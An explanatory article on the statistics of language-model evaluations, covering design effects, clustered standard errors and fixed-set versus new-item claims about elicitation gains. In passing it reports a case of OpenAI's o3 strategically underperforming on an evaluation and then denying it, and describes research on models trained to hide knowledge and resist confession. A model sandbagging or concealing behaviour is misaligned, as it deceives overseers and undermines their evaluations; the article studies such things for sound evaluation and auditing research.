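# Why results on a small set of evaluation items are not independent and identically distributed, and when an elicitation gain generalises

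## Items, runs and the assumption behind a significance test

An evaluation of a language model, a system that generates text and can also act through software tools, measures how often the model succeeds at a task. The result depends a good deal on how the evaluator sets the model up. A model may fail a programming task when given only the instructions, then finish it once the evaluator gives it a command line. An elicitation method is anything an evaluator does after training to bring out what a model can do or knows. It may be a prompt or fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, targeted set of examples. It may also be an agent scaffold, the program that calls the model in a loop, gives it tools and carries out its commands, or an interpretability tool, which reads the model's internal activity instead of its words.

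Researchers usually justify an elicitation method by comparing it with a simpler baseline, such as asking a plain question. They apply both to the same tasks, often a few dozen or fewer, count the successes and report that the method beat the baseline by more than chance would explain. But the error bars may be too narrow because the results are not independent of one another, and the gain may be specific to those tasks and not appear on new ones.

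The unit of an evaluation is the item, which can be a question, a task for an agent, or a test model whose hidden behaviour someone must find. A run is one scored attempt at an item. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network of public bodies that test AI, calls a run a "trial". *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also uses "trial" for a run, and calls an item a "task".

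Two runs of the same item can end differently because a model picks its words partly at random. METR (2024), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do unaided, reports large variation in success across repeated runs with the same agent and prompt, even at "temperature zero", the setting meant to remove the random choice. Each item therefore has a success rate, which takes several runs to estimate. The elicitation gain is the method's success rate minus the baseline's, on one item or averaged over items.

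### Two meanings of "elicitation"

Most evaluators use "elicitation" to mean bringing out a model's capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the aim as unlocking or enhancing abilities that a model already has after training. The techniques include prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a Python interpreter or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. An evaluator who skips this work may call a model harmless when a more skilful user could get dangerous help from it. METR's practical test of whether elicitation has gone far enough is whether another team could quickly and predictably raise the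 model's score on the test tasks. The institute also concedes that current methods are often "poorly transferable across models and tasks", which is a reason to scrutinise any gain measured on only a few models or tasks.

Other researchers use "elicitation" to mean bringing out something that a model conceals. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a fact while denying any knowledge of it. One model gave advice suited to a woman but, when asked, denied knowing the user's gender. Elicitation succeeds if an auditor, which in this study is also a language model, names the secret. The baseline is an auditor without the elicitation technique. The researchers planted the secret, so they can score every guess.

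The two uses overlap, because a model can also hide an ability. Cywiński and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI's model o3 strategically underperformed on a fictional evaluation and then denied having done so. The statistics are also much the same for both uses, since researchers compare a method with a baseline on a set of items and hope that the result will hold for others. However, an item is usually a question or a task in work on capabilities and a whole model in work on concealed knowledge, which limits how many items a research team can have in the second case.

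### Why there are so few items

Items are expensive to produce. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, give the example of CUAD, a test of contract reading. Law students and experienced attorneys labelled its 510 documents at an estimated cost of around $2 million, or nearly $4,000 each. FrontierMath, a mathematics test, drew on more than 60 expert mathematicians but contained only around 300 problems when Bowyer and colleagues wrote, and some of its 23 categories had fewer than three problems. They say that models have largely mastered the big sets of fairly simple questions, so evaluators are turning to specialised sets with very good labels, which often hold only tens to hundreds of examples per task.

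Agent tasks require additional work. Somebody has to build the software environment and write the scoring rule, and Anthropic recommends a reference solution for every task to prove that it is solvable. METR also wants to know how long each task takes a person, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that this requires people to do the tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 (METR, 2026). It estimates that only 31 of the 228 would take a human eight hours or more, up from 14. A claim about day-long work by AI agents based on this suite therefore rests on at most 31 items, however many times METR runs each one.

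Test models are expensive to train. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench* that earlier work offered only a handful of models with known hidden behaviours. Their collection has 56, all built on one open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour by fine-tuning the model either on 6,000 conversations, half of which displayed the behaviour, or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. The resulting models often confessed when asked directly, so the researchers ran an automated search for prompts that drew out confessions, then trained each model in one of two ways to resist them. The 56 models combine 14 behaviours with two ways of planting each and two ways of training against confession. The collection therefore provides 14 different behaviours for testing how well an auditing tool handles varied hidden behaviours.

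Small sets also have a justification other than cost. Anthropic advises teams that are starting out to write 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which a small sample is enough to reveal. More mature agents may need larger and harder sets. This is sensible advice for a team improving its own product, since the tasks reproduce that product's failures. It is less useful to a researcher who claims that a method works in general, because a large effect on 20 tasks may not extend to other tasks.

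Runs, by contrast, require only computing time and scoring. NAAIMES recommends doing several per item, to reduce uncertainty and to see how much the model's output varies, and weighing the number against the budget. METR ran each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI. Sheshadri and colleagues made 16 runs for every combination of test model and tool, or 896 runs per tool. Even a large number of runs can come from very few items.

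### A test on eight invented items

Suppose a team has eight items, A to H. It runs the baseline 20 times on each item and does the same with its new elicitation method, so each arm of the experiment (baseline or method) has 160 runs. These figures are invented.

| Item | Baseline: successes in 20 runs | Method: successes in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 |
| B | 18 | 17 |
| C | 12 | 11 |
| D | 6 | 18 |
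| E | 2 | 14 |
| F | 1 | 1 |
| G | 0 | 0 |
| H | 9 | 8 |
| **Total** | **68 of 160 (42.5%)** | **89 of 160 (55.6%)** |

On item D, the baseline succeeds in 30% of runs and the method in 90%, an elicitation gain of 60 percentage points. On item B, the gain is minus 5 points. The average gain over the eight items is 13.1 points.

Would luck alone often produce a gap of that size? The customary way to answer is a two-proportion z-test, which compares the gap with its standard error. The standard error is the typical amount by which an estimate would vary if the team could repeat the whole experiment many times. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a number called z, and z leads to a p-value: the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the method and the baseline had the same true success rate and the assumptions of the test held. By convention researchers call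 a result statistically significant when the p-value falls below 0.05. (It is not the probability that the method is useless, though people often read it that way.)

The main assumption is that the results are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Results are independent if knowing one does not help predict another. They are identically distributed if they all follow the same distribution, which for successes and failures means that each result has the same chance of being a success. Repeated tosses of a single coin satisfy both conditions.

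The assumption does its work early in the calculation. Take the baseline arm, whose success rate is the average of 160 ones and zeros. If the true success rate is p, a single result has a variance, the standard measure of spread, of p(1 − p). The variance of the sum of all 160 results equals the 160 separate variances added together, plus twice the covariance of every pair of results, where covariance measures how far two results tend to rise and fall together. There are 12,720 such pairs. Independence sets every one of the covariances to zero, and identical distribution gives all the variances the same value. That leaves 160 × p(1 − p) for the sum. Dividing by 160 squared gives the variance of the average, and the square root of that is the standard error:

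standard error of a success rate = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here n is the number of results. For the baseline, which scored 42.5% in 160 runs, the formula gives a standard error of 3.9 percentage points. If even a modest share of those 12,720 covariances were positive and none were negative, the true standard error would be larger, and the analyst could not tell this from the formula.

Next comes the gap between the arms. If runs of the baseline are also independent of runs of the method, the variances of the two success rates simply add up. The test starts from the supposition that both arms share one true rate, so the analyst estimates that rate from all the runs together: 157 successes in 320, or 49.1%. Hence

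standard error of the gap = √( 0.491 × 0.509 × (1/160 + 1/160) ) = 0.056

and z = 0.131 / 0.056, which is 2.35 before rounding.

The analyst uses the central limit theorem to convert z to a probability. As Bowyer and colleagues state the theorem, the average of many i.i.d. results with finite variance is approximately normally distributed, whatever the distribution of the individual results. A normal variable falls 2.35 or more standard errors from its centre, in either direction, about 2% of the time, so p is about 0.02. Estimating the variance of each arm separately gives nearly the same z, and a 95% confidence interval for the gain of roughly 2 to 24 points. The interval excludes zero, as expected from the test result. Bowyer and colleagues point out that the interval and the test are two forms of one calculation and share its assumptions.

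The arithmetic is correct, but it uses only the two totals, 68 and 89, and the number of runs, 160. It doesn't depend on which item, A to H, each success came from, so a table in which every item had improved by two or three successes would have given the same z and p-value. Most readers would nonetheless take this result as decent evidence that the method beats the baseline on tasks of this sort.

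Careful analysts keep track of which item each run came from. METR's protocol averages the runs of each task before combining tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) justifies independence by treating an evaluation's questions as random draws from an infinite, unseen population. Some questions may be easy and others hard, but since nobody knows beforehand which draw will be which, all the scores follow the same distribution. The n in Miller's formula is the number of questions, and he warns that a standard error pooled over repeated answers to the same questions violates the assumption of independent draws. The invented team made 160 runs per arm on eight items, so its n would be 8, and a p-value of 0.02 may not mean what it seems to mean. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* adds that evaluators often leave unclear whether a score describes only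 the questions tested or the wider range of similar questions.

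## How differences between items break the assumption

The eight invented items vary widely in difficulty. The baseline always succeeds on A, never succeeds on G and falls in between on the rest. The pooled standard error of 3.9 points is too small, but unequal difficulty alone never makes the usual error bar too narrow. That happens when several results share one difficulty, either because the team ran the same item many times or because several items come from one source.

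### One run on each item

If the team draws its items at random from a very large pool and runs the baseline once on each, the results are i.i.d., however widely the items in the pool vary in difficulty. Miller models an evaluation as this kind of random draw. Each result's chance of success is the pool's average success rate, μ, so its variance is μ(1 − μ), which is the variance used in the z-test.

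The variation in difficulty is still there, inside μ(1 − μ). If p is the success rate of a single item, then

μ(1 − μ) = variance of p between items + average of p(1 − p) within items

The between-item part of the variance comes from which items happened to be sampled, and the within-item part comes from randomness in a single run. Miller derives this split from the law of total variance. With one run per item, an analyst cannot separate the two parts but does not need to, because the standard error depends only on their sum.

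Now suppose that the team cares only about items A to H and would use the same eight in every repetition of the experiment. The results are still independent, but they are no longer identically distributed, because each item has its own chance of success. The variance of the total number of successes is the sum of the separate variances, p(1 − p) for each item. Let N be the number of items and p̄ the average of their success rates. The sum of the squared rates equals Np̄² plus the sum of the squared deviations from p̄, so

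Σ p(1 − p) = N p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ (p − p̄)²

The first term on the right is the binomial variance, which applies to N independent attempts that all have the same chance p̄ of success. The second term is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative. The true variance is therefore lower than the binomial variance unless all the items are equally difficult.

If the baseline's observed rates are its true ones, the number of successes in a single run on each of the eight items has a variance of 0.925, less than half the binomial figure of 1.955. Item A always succeeds and item G always fails, so neither adds to the variation between repetitions. The binomial formula overstates the variance because it gives both items the same chance of success as the others, close to one half.

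When items differ in difficulty, an analyst who holds the items fixed and uses the binomial formula reports error bars that are too wide. Whether to treat the items as fixed or as drawn from a pool depends on the claim. NIST calls accuracy on the fixed items "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy across the pool "generalized accuracy". With one run per item, unequal difficulty does not make a method look more certain to work than it is under either treatment.

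### Many runs on one item

Two runs of one item are independent once its success rate is known. But drawing the item also determines that rate, which both runs share, so when the rate is unknown, the result of one run is evidence about the other. An analyst who sees nineteen runs of an unidentified item all fail would reasonably expect the twentieth to fail as well.

The size of this dependence follows from the chance that two runs of a randomly drawn item both succeed, which is the average of p² over the pool. If the runs were independent, that chance would be μ². The difference is the variance of p between items, so this variance is the covariance of any two runs of the same item. Of the 12,720 pairs of results in the baseline arm, 1,520 are pairs of runs on a single item, and the z-test treated their covariances as zero, along with all the others.

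Researchers in other sciences have long known about this mistake. The ecologist Hurlbert called it "pseudoreplication", which means counting repeated measurements of one experimental unit as if each came from a different unit. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that language models express, cites the term.

Statisticians measure how much the runs of an item have in common with the intraclass correlation, written ρ (rho):

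ρ = between-item variance / (between-item variance + within-item variance)

ρ is the share of the variance in single-run results that comes from differences between items. When ρ is 0, all items are equally difficult, and repeating a run on the same item is as informative as running a new one. When ρ is 1, the model either always succeeds or always fails on each item, so a second run adds no information.

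With m runs on each of N items, the variance of the overall success rate is

(between-item variance + within-item variance / m) / N

Extra runs shrink only the within-item part. An analyst who pools the runs assumes instead that the whole variance shrinks, and divides the sum of the two parts by Nm. The true variance exceeds the pooled one by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

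*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits the design effect to Kish, who developed it in 1965 for surveys that sample people in groups. The pooled standard error is too small by a factor of the square root of the design effect. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent results that would give the same precision.

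For the baseline arm, the calculation begins by averaging the 20 runs of each item. This leaves eight success rates: 100%, 90%, 60%, 30%, 10%, 5%, 0% and 45%. Their standard deviation is 38.4 points, and dividing by the square root of 8 gives a standard error of 13.6 points, about three and a half times the pooled figure of 3.9. The ratio of the two variances, which is the design effect, is about 12. With m = 20, the formula then gives ρ ≈ 11/19, or 0.58. (Estimating the between-item and within-item variances separately gives 0.54. Eight items are too few to settle the second decimal, and the conclusion does not depend on it.)

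The effective sample size is 160/12, or about 13. For a claim about new items of the same kind, the team's 160 runs give about as much information as one run on each of 13 different items. Two runs per item would have given an effective sample size of about 10. Even with unlimited runs, each item counts for at most 1/ρ independent results, so the eight items together give at most about 14.

If the team claims only that the baseline scores 42.5% on these eight items, the between-item variance does not contribute to the standard error, which is about 2.7 points. The pooled standard error of 3.9 points is therefore too large for this claim, though it is far too small for a claim about similar items.

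Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the same double error on real data. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, ran each problem five times under each of two prompts and scored the answers with the site's own judge. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across models, with a median of 0.744. For the median model, the pooled confidence interval was 2.05 times too narrow for performance on new problems and 1.96 times too wide for performance on those 99. When the intervals accounted for which problem each run came from, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking could not be separated.

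The correlation was so high because, on average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. More runs would therefore add little precision. Zhou and colleagues estimate that even unlimited runs would narrow the median model's interval by at most 14% compared with a single run. They used a low temperature of 0.3, which makes a model's answers more alike from run to run, and they warn that the 14% figure may not hold at higher temperatures or on problems of more moderate difficulty.

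Results on agent tasks depend more on chance, since an agent may meet a slow website or make an early mistake. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use. On its 26 hardest questions, an agent based on GPT-4o had an intraclass correlation of 0.304 and one based on GPT-5 had 0.629. They regard the higher value as good, and it is good for users, because the GPT-5 agent behaves more consistently on a given question. But this consistency also means that repeated runs give an evaluator less information. By the design-effect formula, the GPT-5 agent's 1,664 runs on those questions are equivalent to about 41 independent results, and the GPT-4o agent's to about 83.

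One of the paper's formulas for the standard error mistakenly uses the pooled calculation, dividing by the number of questions times the number of runs. For GPT-5's score of 44.2% on the hardest questions, this gives a standard error of 1.2 points, whereas the design effect implies 7.8. A later formula correctly divides the between-item variance by the number of questions alone. Mustahsan and colleagues use it to calculate that, with a budget of 400 runs and a between-item variance five times the within-item variance, 100 questions with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 questions with 40 runs each.

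Repeated scoring has the same problem. Evaluators often have a language model judge whether an answer is correct, and some ask it several times, but a model that misjudges an answer once will probably misjudge it again. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge each answer ten times. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between judgments of the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

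Tasks with the same average score can differ in how much repeated runs improve precision. NIST compared two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. "Penguins in a Table" contains word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether a logical argument is valid. Results varied more from question to question on the penguin task and more from run to run on the fallacies task. For any one model that scores 83% on both, a single result has the same total variance on each task, 0.83 × 0.17 or about 0.14, but the shares due to questions and to runs differ. Extra runs would therefore improve precision more on the fallacies task, and pooling those runs as if they were independent would do more harm on the penguin task.

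If repeated runs on the same item are the only source of dependence, averaging the runs within each item before any other calculation solves the problem. *scBench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse gene-activity data from single cells, averages three runs on each of 394 items and computes the confidence interval from the 394 averages. This is enough only if the items themselves are independent. The paper argues that they are, since they use different datasets and prompts.

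### Items that share a source

Many test sets don't meet that condition. Several reading questions may concern one passage, and a program may produce fifty variants of a problem from one template. A single author may write all the items on a topic, or an agent may have to fix ten bugs in the same codebase. If the passage is obscure or the codebase is badly organised, the model tends to fail on all the items that share it. Such a group of items is called a cluster. The formulas for runs within an item also apply to items within a cluster, with m now the number of items in each cluster.

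Items can also be related without an obvious common source. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, found that a model's results on different prompts of a benchmark correlate in ways that chance does not explain, and that accounting for these correlations can change the ranking of models. Similar meaning and shared failure points each explained part of the correlation. For instance, two questions by different authors may both require a long multiplication that the model cannot do. An evaluator who groups items only by author would miss that connection.

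For clusters that the evaluator can identify, Miller brought a correction from the social sciences into the evaluation of language models in 2024, the clustered standard error:

(clustered standard error)² = (ordinary standard error)² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the number of results, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two different results from the same cluster, and s̄ is the average of all the scores. The sum covers every such pair in every cluster, counted in both orders. The first term on the right is what an analyst would report if the results were independent. Each product in the second term is positive when both scores are on the same side of the average and negative when they are on opposite sides. The products roughly cancel if results within a cluster are unrelated, but add up to a positive amount if those results tend to succeed or fail together. The sum leaves out pairs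 from different clusters because the method assumes that clusters are independent of each other.

The formula also works for repeated runs if each item counts as a cluster. In the baseline arm, all 20 runs of item A score 1, which is 0.575 above the average of 0.425. Each of A's 380 ordered pairs of runs contributes 0.575², for a total of about 126. Item G's runs are all 0.425 below average and contribute about 69. Item H, whose success rate of 45% is close to the average, contributes about −5 because its successes and failures largely offset one another. The pairs from all eight items total 373, compared with 39 for the formula's first term on the same scale. Dividing their sum, 412, by 160² gives a variance of 0.0161 and a standard error of 12.7 points.

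That is slightly below the 13.6 points found earlier because this calculation in effect divides by 8, while the item-level one divides by 7 to allow for having estimated the average from the same eight rates. The difference is small here, but *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that clustered standard errors are generally too low when there are few clusters, and many benchmarks draw their problems from only two to ten sources.

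Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models on three tests. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34, a factor of about three. On MGSM, which presents each of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, it rose by a factor of 1.88. On RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage, it rose by only 10%. If the clusters were of equal size, these increases would correspond to intraclass correlations of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The increase on RACE-H was small because its clusters are small and the results within them are only weakly correlated.

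Simulations can isolate the effect, because the researcher sets how strongly the items in a cluster depend on one another. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, generated scores for 250 clusters at a time under three settings. The first two had 8 to 16 questions per cluster and the third had 8 to 24, and the share of the variation due to the cluster was 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 respectively. The clustered error averaged about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the ordinary one. The shares of variation apply to a continuous scale that the simulation then converts into right and wrong answers, and Mandujano Reyes cautions that the correlation between the final scores is lower. The error ratios imply a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2, so a correlation of that size can double an error bar once clusters reach about 16 questions.

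Generating items automatically can produce far stronger dependence. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests advice on industrial maintenance with questions derived from a set of rules, about 45 per rule. The correlation between questions from the same rule averaged 0.896 across 30 models, which gives a design effect of about 40. The benchmark's thousands of questions therefore provide about as much information as 130 independent ones. At a score of 75%, accounting for this correlation widens the margin of error from ±1.2 points to ±7.5, and three leading models that had seemed to differ become indistinguishable.

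*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that safety tests can have the same problem, because test writers often build prompts from a modest number of templates and then paraphrase them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that become broadly harmful after narrow training, groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all the answers to them in a single cluster. On one set of tests, this reduced 195 nominal prompts to 75 clusters.

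Test models with hidden behaviours can form clusters too. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in four of their models, so each auditing tool has 64 runs per behaviour. The correlation between those runs has to be measured, but even at 0.1 the design effect would be 7.3, and a tool's 896 runs would carry about as much information as 123 independent runs. Averaging the runs for each test model would not fully solve this, because a tool's results on the four models that share a behaviour could still be correlated.

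An evaluator can usually group items in several ways. A coding task belongs to a repository, a programming language and a level of difficulty, and treating every shared feature as a cluster would leave almost nothing independent. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends clustering on whatever the test's designers drew at random. If they picked passages and then wrote five questions on each, the passage is the cluster. If a test covers fourteen school subjects and the claim concerns only those fourteen, the subjects were not drawn from a larger pool, so the shared difficulty of the chemistry questions is part of what the test is meant to measure. If someone extends the claim to a fifteenth subject, the original fourteen become a small sample of subjects.

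### Small correlations and large clusters

Some measured correlations are much lower than those for programming problems or maintenance rules. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) studied whether a run of earlier "yes" or "no" answers in a conversation sways a model's next verdict. Twelve models judged 63 items, such as pieces of code and forum comments, with and without such a history. The correlation between observations of the same item was 0.066. One likely reason is that Temkit measured the shift from each model's usual verdict on the item, which already removes much of the difference between items.

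With a correlation of 0.066, the invented team's 20 runs per item would have a design effect of 2.3, and its pooled standard error would be too small by a factor of 1.5 instead of 3.5. But even a low correlation produces a large design effect when each item has many observations. Temkit had about 133 per item, so his design effect was nearly 10 and his 8,387 observations gave an effective sample size of about 870. That was still enough to detect the effect he was looking for.

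The 13.6 points calculated above are the standard error of the baseline's success rate, not of the elicitation gain. When the method and the baseline are tested on the same items, a hard item lowers both success rates, so much of its effect cancels out of the difference between them. Clustering can still affect the gain's standard error if the gain is larger in some clusters than in others.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) looked for this in MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, by comparing nine pairs of models that were adjacent in the ranking. For the median pair, the difference between the two models had a within-subject correlation of 0.001. With about 859 questions per subject, even that nearly doubled the variance. For one pair, the correlation was 0.036 and the design effect was 31.5, because the gap between the two models came mainly from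 particular subjects. An analysis that assumed independence estimated that 432 questions would be enough to separate this pair. The corrected estimate was 13,621, more than the whole test contains.

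## These items or items like them: which claim is being tested

The invented team's method raised the average success rate on its eight items by 13.1 points. How strong that evidence is depends on what the team claims. An existence claim is that the model can do one of the tasks at all, and a single successful run may be enough to support it. A fixed-set claim is that the method beats the baseline on items A to H, which requires enough runs on those items to rule out luck. A new-item claim is that the method would also beat the baseline on further items of the same kind, which requires enough items.

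### What a single success shows

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a clear existence result in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, access to a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" and told it to attack. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

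One item was enough for this claim. A model is very unlikely to complete a 32-step attack by accident, so even one completed attempt would have shown that Mythos Preview could carry out this attack, provided that AISI scored it correctly. Other items are easier to get right by luck. Cywiński and colleagues trained a model that concealed the user's gender, and an auditor who knew nothing about the model would still guess the gender correctly about half the time, so a single correct answer would show almost nothing.

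Ten attempts leave the model's success rate on this network very uncertain. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65%. Even the bottom of that range is high for someone worried about attacks, because at a 7% success rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would get through at least once about half the time.

AISI concludes that Mythos Preview is "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it has access to them. The ten attempts support this claim if it means some such systems, but if it means most of them, the evidence is a single item, one network that AISI built. The network's 32 steps are not separate items, because an attacker generally has to complete the earlier steps to reach the later ones. AISI also says that its networks are easier targets than real ones because they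 have no active defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. For these reasons, AISI does not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

A failure is harder to interpret than a success. Mythos Preview did not complete "Cooling Tower", a second simulated network focused on operational technology (the systems that control physical equipment). AISI warned against concluding that the model is bad at attacking such technology, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. It might also have needed more computation. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), and the model's progress was still improving with larger budgets up to that cap. Chance also matters, because a model with a true success rate of 26% fails ten times in a row about one time in twenty.

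In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before, so this established a further existence claim. The claim that the newer version is better than the older one at The Last Ones is a fixed-set claim about one item, and ten attempts per version are too few to settle it. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.37 for the newer version's 6 successes against the older version's 3.

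A success with an elicitation method shows that the model can do the item, but not that it needed the method. Suppose the method succeeds once in 20 runs on some item and the baseline never does. If the method made no difference, that success was just as likely to occur in the baseline's runs.

In the invented data, the baseline solved every item that the method solved at least once. Even on item E, where the method succeeded in 14 runs, the baseline succeeded in 2. The method made success much more frequent on D and E, but an evaluator who only wanted to know which tasks the model can do at all would have learned nothing new from it. Neither procedure solved item G, but twenty failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 14%, so the team could not claim that G is beyond the model.

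### Three standard errors for one gain

The invented team is more likely to want to make a claim about the method than about a single task. To calculate the right standard error, it has to decide what would change if it repeated the experiment.

For a fixed-set claim, the team would use items A to H again, and only the luck of the individual runs would differ. Let b be an item's success rate with the baseline and e its success rate with the elicitation method. With m runs per arm on each of N items,

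(fixed-set standard error)² = Σ [ b(1 − b) + e(1 − e) ] / (N²m)

The sum is 0.925 for the baseline and 0.9625 for the method, for a total of 1.8875. Dividing by 8² × 20 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.8 percentage points. The gain of 13.1 points is 3.4 times the standard error, so p is about 0.0006, and the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 21 points. The team can be confident that the method does better than the baseline on average over these eight items.

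Sometimes that is all a team needs to know. If a company's agent has to do the same eight jobs every night, it doesn't matter how the method would perform on a ninth. The company should still check that an equally weighted average is the right measure, because the whole gain comes from D and E, and the company may care more about the other six jobs.

For a new-item claim, the team has to imagine repeating the experiment with eight fresh items from the same source. The elicitation gains would then differ as well, because the method helps some items much more than others. From A to H, the gains in the invented data are 0, −5, −5, 60, 60, 0, 0 and −5 points. If g is the gain on one item and ḡ is the average gain, then

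(new-item standard error)² = Σ (g − ḡ)² / ( N(N − 1) )

This gives 10.3 points. Dividing the average gain by 10.3 gives 1.28, which statisticians call t instead of z because the spread is estimated from only a few values. The analyst compares t with a distribution that has fatter tails than the normal one, by an amount that depends on the degrees of freedom, here 8 − 1 = 7. The resulting p-value is about 0.24, and the 95% interval runs from −11 to +37 points. On this evidence, the method might do harm or help a great deal on average over similar items. The t-test is only approximate here because the gains, six near zero and two of 60 points, are far from normally distributed.

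The new-item standard error of the gain is 10.3 points, smaller than the 13.6 points found earlier for the baseline's success rate alone, because both arms were tested on the same items. If the team had tested the baseline and the method on different sets of eight items, the standard error of the gain would have been about 19 points.

| Calculation | What a repetition would draw afresh | Standard error | p-value | 95% interval |
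|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-set | The runs | 3.8 points | 0.0006 | 6 to 21 points |
| Pooled | A new item for every run | 5.6 points | 0.02 | 2 to 24 points |
| New-item | The eight items and their runs | 10.3 points | 0.24 | −11 to 37 points |

The pooled z-test from the start has a standard error of 5.6 points, which is too large for a claim about items A to H and far too small for a claim about further items. The pooled error bar for the baseline has the same problem. The test would have been correct if the team had drawn a new item for each of its 320 runs.

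Suppose the method makes no difference on average over all items of this kind, but its gains vary from item to item as widely as they do in the invented data. A team that drew eight items and ran the pooled test would find a statistically significant difference, in either direction, roughly 29% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With the fixed-set standard error, this false-alarm rate would be about 46%. Increasing the runs per arm on each item from 20 to 100 would raise the pooled test's rate to about 61%, because the extra runs shrink its standard error but do not reduce the spread of gains between items. Even with unlimited runs, the correct standard error for new items would fall only from 10.3 to about 9.5 points.

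### The fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists ran into this problem decades ago in studies of how people respond to words. An experimenter might show the same nouns and verbs to several dozen participants and find that people respond faster to the nouns. Someone who repeated the study would recruit other participants and might also choose other nouns and verbs, but the usual analysis allowed only for the change of participants. In statistical terms, it treated participants as a random factor, meaning a sample from a larger group, and words as a fixed factor, meaning the only ones of interest.

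The blog post *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* traces the criticism to a 1964 paper by Coleman and says that Herb Clark made it prominent in 1973 with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, quote Coleman's complaint that many studies of verbal behaviour have "little scientific point" if their conclusions cover only the words used. The blog post adds that leaving out the variation between stimuli is not always an error, and that the right choice is sometimes debatable. A researcher who is interested only in the words used, for example, can leave it out.

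In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with linguistic materials and counted how often various tests found an effect that was not there. Tests that allowed for variation between participants alone, or between items alone, could in extreme cases give false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. Tests that allowed for both became very conservative when items differed little or when participants responded to the treatment in much the same way. Correcting for item variation can therefore reduce the power to detect real effects when items vary little.

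Even so, the mistake remained common. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, point to studies of implicit attitudes, in which participants see photographs of particular African American and White people. The researchers want to learn about attitudes to the groups, but seldom take into account that they could have used other photographs. Judd and colleagues blame this partly on the traditional analysis of variance, which makes it difficult to treat participants and stimuli as random at the same time. They recommend mixed models, which estimate the variation between participants and between stimuli together and include both in the uncertainty about the average effect. Westfall and colleagues cite this paper, among other work, for the finding that ignoring the variation between stimuli often pushes the false-positive rate above 50% under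 realistic conditions.

Westfall and colleagues then applied the idea to brain imaging. They compare two possible titles for the same paper. In one, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the other, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Almost any researcher would choose the second title, but the usual analysis supports only the first. Of 100 imaging experiments they sampled from the literature, 63 used several stimuli in a way that clearly called for an analysis that generalises to new stimuli. They knew of no primary imaging study that had modelled both participants and stimuli as random.

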